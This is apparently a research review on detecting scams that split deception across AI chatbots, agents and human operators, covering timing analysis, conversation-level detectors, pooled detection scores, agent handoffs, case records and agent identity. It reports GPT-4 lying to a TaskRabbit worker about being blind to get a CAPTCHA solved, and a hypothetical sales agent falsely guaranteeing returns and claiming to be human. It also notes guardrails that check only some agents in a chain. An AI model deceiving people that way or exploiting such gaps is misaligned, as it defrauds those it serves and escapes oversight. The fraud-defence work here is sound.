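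Li's method relies on the software that wakes most agents at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, but a person can prompt it at any time. Li measured how regular the posting was with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.16. Gaps of 0.5, 12, 1, 0.5 and 6 hours have the same average but give about 1.13. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

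Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Another 46,094 agents had posted too little to classify. Li had no accounts with known operators to check these labels against, so their accuracy is unknown.

Irregular timing can also come from software. A script that publishes four posts at once every twelve hours has a coefficient of about 1.7, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) found that more than half of 174,458 Moltbook agents had at some point published several posts in a row less than a second apart. That study treats such bursts as physically impossible for an agent with a person in the loop, whereas Li's rule could count similar behaviour as a sign of human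 influence.

The same study used bursts, volume, duplicate text and synchronised posting to classify 66.1% of the agents as "puppets", its term for coordinated inauthentic accounts. This figure is not comparable with Li's 54.8%, which measures something else. Only 27 agents met the test for synchronised posting, so nearly all of the total comes from bursts and repeated text, which a badly configured agent could produce alone.

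Li mainly checked the timing method using an outage, when a security breach took Moltbook offline and owners afterwards had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as proof that people came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li explains a rise in autonomous accounts over the first few days by stating that scheduled agents needed no reconnection and returned before people did. The two explanations contradict each other. The length of the outage is also uncertain, because Li gives 44 hours but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

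The finding that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent also adds little evidence of human involvement. Li could classify only four of the six originators by the timing of their posts, and four agents picked at random from the classified group would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones. Other evidence does support human involvement, including a flaw that let people post as any agent.

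Human and automated posting may not divide cleanly. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner who tells an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours has decided everything important about its posts, but their timing would look autonomous.

Writing style doesn't settle whether a person or an agent wrote a post either. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that agents tended to resemble their own owners in topics, values, emotion and style, even when the agents had no public description. An agent that sounds like its owner may have picked up the owner's habits from everyday use.

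The strongest result from Moltbook is about links between accounts. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in one large sample and posted almost all of them on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their comments were more varied than the average user's, so a search for repeated text might have missed them. The varied text leaves some doubt about whether one person ran all four accounts, but the timing is hard to explain without coordination.

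### What carries over to private chat

Chu and colleagues took their entropy method for analyzing the timing of tweets from an earlier study of bots in Yahoo! chat. Even an encrypted messaging service has the message times this method needs, and two people who chat every day will exchange 100 messages far sooner than most Twitter users post 100 tweets.

But posting times are less informative in a private chat than in a feed. Li left comments out of the timing measure because they are reactions to other people's activity, and nearly every message in a private chat is a reaction. If Ruth answers her adviser at odd hours, his replies will come at odd hours too, whether he is a person or a program. The delay between her message and his answer would be more useful. A sudden change in that delay might mark a handoff between a person and a program, although it might also mean that he had gone to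 work or fallen asleep.

Ng's idea of comparing an account with its own past could carry over in the same way. But if a few tweets a day produce noisy scores, a few short messages will too. The method also can't detect a mixture that never changes, as when an operator runs every message through a translator.

Most of the other Twitter signals depend on public behaviour. A private chat has no hashtags or retweets, and a scammer may have no visible followers. Outside researchers are also rightly unable to collect millions of private chats to test a detector on.

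Looking for coordination is more promising, but the pattern in romance scams would differ from that in influence campaigns. An influence campaign has to reach many people while a subject is in the news, so its posts tend to cluster in time. A romance scam has no such deadline, so one target may receive a first greeting on the day another receives a demand for money. A search for messages sent within the same three minutes would miss this kind of coordination. A better sign would be multiple accounts sending strangers to the same web address, each after about a week of friendly chat.

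The cyborg label would be even less useful in chat than on Twitter. Banks, airlines and shops routinely and legitimately let software answer first and a person take over, so a service that flagged every account with signs of both human and automated writing would mostly flag customer support.

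## Why checks on single messages and accounts miss a divided deception

Signs of automation don't reliably indicate fraud in private chat, so many safety tools check the content of messages instead. Most of these tools check one message at a time, which works when a scam puts its threat or demand into a single message but not when most of the scam is weeks of pleasant conversation.

### Filters that read one message at a time

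Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to screen text: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations of each of four types: romance-baiting scams, tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. Each romance dialogue ran for seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day and covered only contact and trust-building. The researchers ran each tool on every turn and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered the tool.

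Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the shopping scams, but only 2.0% of the romance scams. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance scams and Perspective flagged 1.6%. Neither tool flagged any tax or shopping scams.

The researchers counted every flag on a romance scam as a mistake because the tools had flagged the conversations for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment. In their results table, "FPR" means the share of flagged conversations that were flagged for a wrong reason, rather than the usual false positive rate. The figure is 100% for every tool on the romance scams, so no tool flagged a romance scam for being a scam. The usual false positive rate comes from the ordinary chats, where Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool each flagged one in 250.

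A flag raised for the wrong reason might still be informative, since OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance scams and only one ordinary chat. But a tool has many chances to make a mistake in a dialogue of several hundred turns, and honest flirting would probably trigger it too.

All three tools date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's and Google's were designed mainly to detect toxic or harmful speech, not fraud, so it is unsurprising that they flagged none of the tax scams. The comparison also makes the cruder tax scams easier to detect, because those dialogues included the threats, while the romance dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. Llama Guard might have done better on the romance scams if that final stage had been included.

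### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues call for tools that follow a conversation over time and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes such a tool. A language model updates a summary of the chat every few messages and uses it with the latest messages to judge whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. A separate component checks single messages.

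The researchers tested each component alone on 278 conversations, of which 128 were scams of eight kinds. The single-message component caught 25.0% of the scams, and the conversation component caught 98.4%. They also tested each component on LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real romance frauds with a median length of 469 messages. The single-message component caught 7.1% of these, or about six, and the conversation component caught all 83.

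The single-message component caught all 287 phishing texts in another test. But it appears to run only on messages that contain a link, phone number or email address, so it would skip a request for £4,000 that had none of these. This design partly explains the gap between the two components.

In a cleaner comparison, one model read different amounts of the same conversations. In the mixed set, it caught 60.9% of scams when it read the last six messages, 82.0% when it read the last 16 and 96.9% when it read the full transcript. Among the long romance frauds, it caught 48.2% with the last six messages and 97.6% with the full transcript. A company that receives a target late in a scam, with no record of what came before, is in a similar position to the model when it read only the end.

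In the romance frauds, the full system's first warning came at a median of message 6, long before any request for money. The system may be good at detecting fraud early, or it may raise alarms too readily. LoveFraud02 cannot show which, because it contains no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%.

The mixed set included 150 honest conversations, and the system flagged four of them (2.7%). Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 harder ones that opened like scams but were innocent, such as a wrong-number text or a relative asking for help. The system flagged five (6.6%), including two of the ten wrong-number chats. None of the 76 showed an honest couple getting to know each other online, so the most important false positive rate for romance scams is still unknown. When 100 volunteers assessed 12 conversations without help, they identified scams 73.5%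 of the time but recognised honest conversations as safe only 49.5% of the time.

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict that the next turn in a conversation would begin the final stage of a scam, such as a demand for payment. It used 11,573 scam conversations that language models had reconstructed from reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. At a 10% false positive rate, the alerts came an average of 1.3 to 2 turns before the final stage. A rule that only counted turns gave 1.8 turns' notice and ranked turns by risk better than all four general-purpose language models in the test, none of which is a current leading model.

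These results look worse for defenders than they are. Every conversation was a scam, so the "false positives" were early turns of real scams, where a warning would have been welcome. Recognising a scam may be easier than telling when it will reach its last step. But Sun and colleagues note that the first contact, and sometimes the first exchange after it, can look ambiguous, and in a divided scam those messages may be all that one company sees.

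All these detectors work from a single record of the conversation. Ruth's conversation was split between two records, one with the chatbot's provider and one with the messaging service, and the tests did not measure how much this split weakens detection.

### What splitting the evidence costs

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much these checks can miss. Suppose a detector gives every message a suspicion score. Honest messages average 0 and deceptive ones 0.5, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. The two curves overlap so much that a random deceptive message outscores a random honest one only 64% of the time. Suppose also that all scores are independent, that each target receives 40 messages, and that the total false positive rate must be 0.1%.

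An observer who sees all 40 messages can add up their scores. The total has a variance of 40 and a standard deviation of √40 ≈ 6.32. Honest totals average 0, and deceptive totals average 40 × 0.5 = 20. Only 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above its average, so the alarm threshold is 3.09 × 6.32 ≈ 19.5. The average deceptive total is slightly above this threshold, so about 53% of deceptive totals exceed it.

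Now suppose four companies see ten messages each and share nothing. Any of them can raise the alarm, so to keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1%, each can have a rate of only about 0.025%. This puts the threshold 3.48 standard deviations above the honest average. For ten messages the standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.16, so each company needs a total of 11.0 to raise the alarm, but its ten deceptive messages total only 5 on average. Each company catches about 2.9% of deceptive conversations, so the chance that at least one of the four catches a given one is 1 − 0.971⁴ ≈ 11%.

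With 40 separate message checks, each can have a false positive rate of only 0.0025%, so it can flag only messages that score at least 4.06. A deceptive message scores that high about 0.019% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 1 − (1 − 0.00019)⁴⁰, which is less than 1%.

The stricter thresholds explain only part of the loss. If each of the four companies used the full 0.1% rate, they would together catch about 24%, but they would also raise nearly four times as many false alarms. Most of the remaining gap comes from each company having too little evidence.

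The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common deception is, as well as on these detection rates. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are deceptive. Each of the three arrangements then raises about 999 false alarms. The single observer also raises about 529 correct alarms, so 35% of its alarms are correct. The four companies raise about 110 correct alarms, and the message checks raise only seven or eight.

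| Arrangement | Score needed for an alarm | Average deceptive score | Deceptive conversations caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer of 40 messages | 19.5 | 20 | 53% | 35% |
| Four observers of 10 messages each | 11.0 | 5 | 11% | 10% |
| 40 checks of one message each | 4.06 | 0.5 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A false positive rate of 0.1% is lower than current research has demonstrated. If Adnan and colleagues' system were run on the same million conversations, its 2.7% rate would produce about 26,600 false alarms alongside 984 correct ones, so fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct. At the 6.6% rate from the harder conversations, about 1.5% would be correct. Showing that a detector's true rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 honest conversations with no false alarms, or more conversations if any occurred.

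### Sharing scores instead of text

Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with networks of radar sensors, because sending all the raw data to one place was expensive. They developed the theory of decentralized detection to work out what each sensor should send to a "fusion center", which makes the final decision. Tsitsiklis notes in *Decentralized Detection* that sensors can send likelihoods instead of raw observations. A likelihood is the probability of the observations if a given explanation is true.

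With two explanations, honest and deceptive, the ratio of the likelihoods is enough. *Distributed Detection over Noisy Networks* (2011) gives the logarithm of this ratio for normally distributed noise. For a message with score x, it is

L = (m₁ − m₀) × (x − (m₁ + m₀)/2) / σ²

where m₁ and m₀ are the average deceptive and honest scores and σ² is the variance. With averages of 0.5 and 0 and a variance of 1, this becomes L = 0.5x − 0.125. The likelihood ratios of independent messages multiply, so their logarithms add. Each company can add up L for its own ten messages and pass on that one number. The sum of the four numbers is exactly what an observer of all 40 messages would have calculated, so detection returns to 53% without anyone sharing the text.

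Suppose each company's ten scores add up to 5, the average for a deceptive conversation. No company's total is near the single-company threshold of 11.0, so nobody raises an alarm. But the companies' combined total is 20, above the shared threshold of 19.5.

Even a yes-or-no answer from each company would recover much of the loss. If the four companies each sent only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" and all used the same threshold, the best rule would be to raise the alarm when at least three sent "suspicious". With the total false positive rate still at 0.1%, this rule would catch about 35% of deceptive conversations. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, likewise find that the first few bits carry most of the useful information in many sensor problems.

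For the voting rule to work, each company would have to report "suspicious" at a total of only 4.8, which about 6% of honest conversations reach. That signal is too weak for any company to use as its own alarm. Tsitsiklis makes the general point that the best message for a sensor to send can be a very poor decision by itself. A company that reports only the cases it is sure about would withhold most of the information the others need.

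The exact result also requires every company to use the same scale. A commercial "risk score" of 87 out of 100 can be converted to a likelihood ratio only after someone has measured how often honest and deceptive conversations receive that score. The companies must also know that their four numbers concern the same target.

A written summary is a less exact substitute for the full text than the running score in the calculation. Adnan and colleagues estimate that, for the long romance frauds, their system's summaries cut the text the model had to read by a factor of about 23. But when the model judged the mixed set from the summary alone, without the other checks, it caught 93.8% of scams instead of 98.4%. The running score loses nothing because the calculation's assumptions specify exactly what matters in each message, but a summary of a real conversation may omit something that matters.

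### Where the simple model fails

The calculation assumes that message scores are independent once we know whether the conversation is honest or deceptive, but in practice they would be correlated. An honest man who writes through a translation tool might score slightly high on every message, and collecting more of his messages would not average this out. If every pair of scores had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the 40-message total would rise from 6.3 to 14. Combining the evidence would still help, but much less. The single observer would catch about 5% of deceptive conversations instead of 53%, and the four separate companies would catch about 3%.

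Correlation also makes it harder to know what to share. Chamberland and Veeravalli warn that without independence, finding the best design quickly becomes computationally intractable. In a mixed pipeline, for example, a model provider may draft a message that a messaging service carries. Both companies would score the same words, so adding their scores would count the evidence twice.

A single blatant message can reverse the ranking of the three arrangements. Suppose 39 messages look entirely honest and one demand for money has an average score of 6. The separate message checks would catch the demand about 97% of the time. The 40-message total would catch it only about 2% of the time, because random variation in the other 39 scores would usually hide it. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of check, as Adnan and colleagues do. Splitting the conversation would do little to hide such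 a demand if one company could read the message. In Ruth's case, the messaging service could read it unless the chat was encrypted.

In a long friendly conversation, each honest-looking message lowers the running log-likelihood ratio by an average of 0.125, so 200 of them would lower it by 25 and outweigh the first signs of a scam. CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change at an unknown time, such as when a closer takes over an account, prevents this by resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a version for several sensors, in which each sensor tests its own data for the change and a fusion center combines their decisions.

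### When the alarm comes too late

The calculation so far uses all 40 messages at once, but a real detector could decide as they arrive. The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the log-likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Veeravalli showed in a doctoral thesis that, under certain conditions on how the sensors share information, the best rule for a fusion center has a similar structure.

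Suppose an observer raises an alarm once the messages are 1,000 times as likely under deception as under honesty. An honest conversation has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the alarm, however long it lasts. In a deceptive conversation, the log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of 0.125 per message, so it takes about 55 messages to reach 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. An observer who saw only every fourth message would also need to see about 55, so the alarm would come after about 220 messages in the full conversation.

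In that case, splitting the conversation delays detection but does not prevent it. Ruth's conversation was split by stage instead, so the chatbot's provider had ten minutes of messages and would have received no more evidence by waiting. The messaging service, if it could read the chat, would have kept receiving messages for two weeks and might have caught the adviser before the transfer.

A scam sometimes raises suspicion only after the victim has paid. In an example from *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026), a bank calls a customer about $500 he has already paid in gift cards. He explains only after several exchanges that someone claiming to be from his electricity company had threatened to cut off his power. The paper's system uses such details to try to identify the kind of scam. On 1,115 customer-service conversations, it chose the right one of six broad tactics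 84.4% of the time. This result does not show how well it separates scams from honest payments.

Such a call can bring together evidence that no company has shared, because the customer was present at every stage. But it works only if the customer answers honestly, and scammers coach victims on how to answer, as "Anthony Adams" did with Annika Gustafson in the Scam Empire case.

A late alarm is more useful when the scammer takes the money in stages. Ruth sent her £4,000 in one transfer, so a call the next day could only have helped her try to recover it. Gustafson lost her savings over five months, so an alarm after her first payment of about $250 could have saved nearly all of them.

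## Handoffs in ordinary AI agent systems and the records they need

Lawful businesses also pass customers from software to people, and the software's makers publish instructions for doing it. The software is often an AI agent, which uses a model both to talk and to take actions, such as sending an email or transferring a call.

Sales teams most resemble the scams in structure. Microsoft offers an agent that researches prospects, emails them, follows up when they don't reply, handles their objections and hands leads to a salesperson. Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Development Implementation Guide* describes a similar product, which answers questions and books meetings before a human seller takes over. The Scam Empire call centers also separated early persuasion from later selling, with conversion and retention teams. Support lines also hand customers over when a chatbot escalates a complaint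 or a voice agent transfers a call. To tell an honest handoff from a dishonest one, a reviewer needs to know what each side told the customer and how much the second side knew about the first.

### What the next person receives

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's program for building AI agents, an agent can send the whole conversation to the staff member who takes over. It also sends labelled facts, which by default include the conversation's ID, the AI agent's ID, the customer's recent phrases and the topics those phrases triggered. A developer can add a private note. No default field records what the AI agent told the customer, so a staff member has to read the transcript to find out.

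The labelled facts can also be incomplete. If two parts of a conversation store a value under the same name, only the latest value reaches the staff member. If a customer first gives a budget of £5,000 and later gives £20,000, the staff member might see only the second figure.

The transcript may not arrive either. A business that uses another company's contact-center software has to build its own connection to extract the transcript, according to Microsoft's *Configure handoff to any generic engagement hub*. In the simplest escalation, the AI agent gives the customer a plain link to a support website, without passing on the conversation history.

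In phone handoffs, the person taking over often gets a short spoken message. ElevenLabs' *Transfer to number* describes one message for the caller and a separate summary for the human operator. By default, the AI agent then leaves the call. With Vapi's *Configure warm transfer modes*, a business can choose a fixed message or a generated summary. The operator hears it before the customer joins, so the customer has no chance to correct it. Twilio's tool passes on a stated reason for the transfer, while other details are optional. In Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio handoff*, the AI agent goes silent and the software adds a human participant, so the conversation can continue in one place.

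LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, says lost context is the most common complaint when an agent transfers a call. It recommends sending a full transcript with timestamps as well as a summary. A manager at the software company Boomi says sales staff miss things even when they have a recording and a transcript, because the important points are hard to pick out. Boomi's solution is an AI-written summary. Both companies are promoting their own products and neither gives figures, but the problem they describe is plausible. A summary written to help close a sale will cover what the customer wants, but may leave out what the AI agent promised.

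AI agents also hand customers to each other. With OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the second agent sees the entire earlier conversation by default, but developers can filter it. One ready-made filter removes every record of the tools the first agent used, such as a search or a refund. ElevenLabs transfers the customer without telling them unless the business writes a message for it. According to ElevenLabs' *Agent transfer*, individual messages in the transcript have no agent ID, so a reviewer has to use the point of transfer to work out which agent wrote each one.

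Automatic checks can leave gaps at these handoffs. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's software runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. If a business attached its check for false promises only to the closing agent, the earlier agent's replies would go unchecked.

### A false promise and a clean sales call

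Suppose Daniel, who is 61, asks about a five-year bond on an investment firm's website, and an AI agent called Maya answers. When he asks whether he could lose money, it tells him the 8% annual return is guaranteed. When he asks whether Maya is a real person, it says yes. Both answers are false. Maya then sends a summary to Tom, a salesperson: "Has £20,000 to invest. Asked about risk, question answered. Ready to buy."

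Tom phones and asks whether Daniel has any questions left. Daniel says no, because Maya was very clear about the return. Tom reads out the standard warning that investments can lose value, and Daniel buys the bond.

A reviewer who read only the AI transcript would find two false statements but no sale, and might treat them as a harmless mistake. One who heard only the call would find a polite salesperson who invited questions and read the warning. A reviewer with both records would learn that Daniel paid £20,000 after a false promise, and would understand what he meant by "very clear about the return". Daniel may have taken Tom's warning for a formality.

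To determine what Tom knew, the reviewer would also need the summary as it appeared on his screen and a log of whether he opened the transcript. No sentence in the summary was strictly false, but "question answered" hid that the answer was wrong.

The firm is the most obvious candidate for responsibility, because it had the AI agent deal with customers and took the money. Tom's responsibility depends on what he saw. If he read the promise and stayed quiet, he was acting much more like the closer in a scam. The firm's responsibility also depends on whether it told the AI agent to claim to be human or the model made up the claim. The software supplier and the model provider could also share responsibility, depending on the law and their contracts.

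Suppliers and businesses often cannot see each other's part of the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Breeze, the software company HubSpot's tool for businesses to set up their own AI agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of an agent, and the business that deploys it cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Daniel's firm could honestly say that it never saw the promise, and its supplier that it didn't know the agent was selling bonds.

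### When software hires the person

The handoff can also start when software hires a person to do something it cannot do itself. In a 2023 test described in OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. It asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, had a researcher carry out the model's browsing commands, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could hire a worker unaided.

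RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people by posting tasks, choosing workers and paying them through escrow. The platform holds the money until the requester approves the work. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported more than 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman now advertises over 787,000 profiles. These are the platform's own counts, and they are weak evidence of how much work takes place. The JURIST commentator, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity.

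The best evidence about actual use comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. Only 37 were marked completed, and 35 of those had no worker recorded as hired. Because one task can ask for hundreds of people, the tasks offered 12,049 places for workers. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many places had been filled, but even the higher one is only about 2.4%. The site was then two weeks old, so these numbers may be out of date. Y Combinator's page for the company mentions later projects, including data collection and a laundromat managed by AI, but not how many tasks have been completed.

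Software posted at least some of the tasks. About a third (99) arrived through channels built for programs, 52 through the platform's API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. A person can use either channel by hand, and a program can operate the ordinary website, so the channel does not prove who was in charge. One MCP account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three display names, one of them "Claude".

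A worker could not have learned any of this from the platform's label for the type of requester, which was "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the software channels.

Some of the tasks were plainly abusive. One was to pose as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings for $60 an hour, and others were to create email accounts in bulk. The paper gives a total of 51 abusive tasks (17%) in one place, but its six categories add up to 35 (12%). Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier researchers who found that about 30% of tasks on the ordinary freelancing site Freelancer.com were abusive, so the problem existed before software began hiring people.

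Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 tasks, of which only one was benign. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes through the people it hires. Mehta and Deshkumar found clearer evidence that people used the software channels to commit abuse than that AI agents chose to. They could not rule out a human operator behind any of the MCP accounts.

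In either case, the worker may not know the task's purpose. One automated system hired people to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, where software collected them. That might be harmless research, but a worker who sees only the task description cannot tell. In the same way, someone hired to make a reassuring video call could become part of a scam while knowing even less than Tom did.

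### What a case record should hold

A case record, which here would follow Daniel from the web chat to the purchase, needs six kinds of entry.

| Entry | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|
| A lasting case identifier | One number shared by the web chat, the transfer, Tom's call and the payment |
| Who or what acted | Maya is an AI agent, running a named model and version; Tom is a person |
| On whose authority | The investment firm, the employee who set up the AI agent, and what the firm allowed it and Tom to do |
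| Claims and disclosures | The guaranteed 8%, the claim to be human and Tom's risk warning, all in the exact words |
| Information passed on | The summary as Tom saw it, and whether he opened the transcript |
| The action that followed | The £20,000 purchase, its date and time, and any later complaint or refund |

The identifier has to carry over when a case moves to another channel. Copilot Studio's conversation ID covers the chat with the AI agent, but if Tom calls from a separate phone system, someone has to copy the ID into the call record. Otherwise a reviewer would have to match the two records by name and time.

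The entry for who acted should come from the system that controls the login, not from a display name. On RentAHuman, the account with three display names kept one ID. The platform's server also gave the ID a prefix identifying the channel, which is how Mehta and Deshkumar found the 99 tasks labeled human. For an AI-assisted operator, the record should name both the software that drafted a message and the person who sent it, because "human" alone would be true but incomplete.

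The record should keep the exact wording of claims because a summary can change their meaning. For example, the summary "discussed expected returns" could describe either a careful explanation or a false guarantee. The simplest solution is to keep the transcript and mark the promises in it. The record should also include the AI agent's instructions from that day, because the firm may have changed them since.

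Such a record would hold a lot of private information about people who only asked a question. A firm could delete most transcripts after a short period, keep for longer those that led to a payment, and limit who may open any transcript.

### What existing proposals supply

Several proposals already cover the second and third entries, who acted and on whose authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The user would issue a signed digital credential containing the agent's identifier and the limits on what it may do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that people already use when they let an app read their calendar.

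Many AI agents operate a user's account as if they were the user, so the service has a record of the user but not of the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both.

Recording two names is enough for one person and one agent, but not for a chain in which agents pass work to other agents. *AIP* (2026) notes that ordinary OAuth credentials contain no record of such a chain, and proposes a record that grows at each handoff, while permissions can become narrower. It lists seven properties that agent identity needs and finds that no system in its survey covers more than four. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal argument that one agent whose identity nobody can verify undermines the checks on every agent after it.

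These chains include people too, but most of the proposals concentrate on software. *Provable Authority* (2026) is more useful for mixed pipelines because it uses one record of authority for both human staff and AI agents. Before a transaction, the system checks current authority and spending limits, then issues a single-use credential.

The last entry is the action that followed. *Provable Authority* describes one way to record it, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed approval to the transaction's details and returns a receipt. Such a receipt could prove that Daniel approved £20,000 for the bond, but not that he believed the return was guaranteed.

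Some systems check combinations of actions as well as single ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one, Bounded Agents, that keeps a history of the session and rejects forbidden combinations. That could catch an AI agent making two requests that are harmful only together, but it would not cover Tom's phone call.

Tracing standards could supply the case identifier. Trace Context, from the web standards body W3C, lets programs pass a shared identifier with each request so engineers can follow the request through many systems. A phone call between two people would not appear in the trace unless the firm's phone software also recorded the identifier.

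Under any of these proposals, checking permission alone would not have stopped Maya's false promise, because the firm had authorised the AI agent to talk to customers and a valid credential would have confirmed that. Credentials also don't record what an agent told a customer or what Tom learned from the summary. Those two entries matter most in Daniel's case, and the firm needs conversation logs for them.

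### How much current products disclose and log

For the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues examined public documents for 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Makers of business products generally leave the duty to tell people to the company that uses the agent. In Daniel's case, that would be the investment firm, which stood to gain a sale by not telling him.

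The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. That goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers read documents and did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may disclose it even though their makers did not document this.

Logging varied among the agents. Ten gave detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. For many business products, the researchers could not tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Companies would use these products for sales or support, where case records would most need this information.

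Websites also have trouble recognising agents. Seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that sites could verify their origin. The signature identifies the product, but a site would still need a delegation credential to determine who the agent was acting for.

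The Index covers only general-purpose agents from prominent developers, so it leaves out specialised sales bots and anything a fraud group has built for itself.

### Records that criminals do not control

Criminals will not keep honest case records, but the companies whose services they use could create many of the entries. On RentAHuman, requesters could choose misleading display names, but the server still recorded the channel they used. Anthropic could read the dating-app studio's instructions to Claude, whatever the studio told its users. A group that runs its own model and recruits workers privately would leave far fewer records.

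Investigators sometimes obtain criminals' own records, such as the agents' notes in Scam Empire, through leaks or raids, but they cannot plan on it.

A missing record could be a warning sign if most honest sellers kept one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sellers are fraudulent, and all 20 are unable to produce a proper record, as are 10% of the honest sellers. A regulator who asked everyone would find 118 sellers without records, of whom only 20, or about 17%, were fraudulent. A missing record would therefore be a good reason to question a seller further but a poor reason to shut it down, especially since small firms would probably have the worst records.

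A dishonest firm could also edit its records. If Daniel complained, it might delete Maya's promise from the transcript. It would have more trouble hiding the deletion if the software supplier held a separate copy or if Daniel had saved the chat.

The strongest case for these records is in businesses that are not criminal. Tom could use the record to show that he never saw the promise. The firm could search its other transcripts for the same words, then use the case identifiers to find every customer who heard them and went on to buy.

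## Linking evidence across companies

Fraudsters have to move each target from one service to another, and whatever they use for the move, such as a link or a phone number, usually ends up in two companies' records. In Ruth's case, the chatbot gave her a link to a messaging app. The model provider has that link in the chat text, and the messaging service has the account the link opened. Neither record looks suspicious by itself, but together they connect the chatbot to the adviser.

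Such a match also shows companies that their suspicion scores concern the same target, which they must know for sharing scores instead of text to work.

| Trace | Who holds it | What it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Link or promotional code | The advertising platform or model provider that carried it, and the site or app it opens | An advert or chatbot with the account that took over |
| Reused phone number | The phone company that supplied it, and any messaging service where it opened an account | Several personas, or a call and a chat |
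| Reused web domain | The domain seller, the hosting company, and platforms that carried links to it | Different brands and different targets |
| Request to change channel | The target, and the service she is leaving if it can read her messages | The end of one chat and the start of another |
| Payee account or cryptocurrency wallet | The banks or exchange, the target, and a messaging service that can read the chat | Different victims of the same group |

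A domain is easy to replace, so a match on one may be useful for only a few days. A payee account is harder to replace because somebody has to open or lend it. A match is stronger evidence when the shared trace is rarer. Two adverts with the same tracking code almost certainly come from the same people, while two sites at the same large hosting company may have nothing else in common.

Companies never make most of these matches. PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* describes a bank with a rise in reports of fake transfer requests, a phone company with odd text-message patterns and a search engine with a cluster of new lookalike domains. Each uses what it has to protect its own customers, but almost none share it with the others.

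### A lead from WhatsApp

In one case where a match did happen, WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead about scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes the network of ChatGPT accounts that the company's investigators then found and banned. The network very likely originated in Cambodia, and OpenAI thinks it was probably working in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

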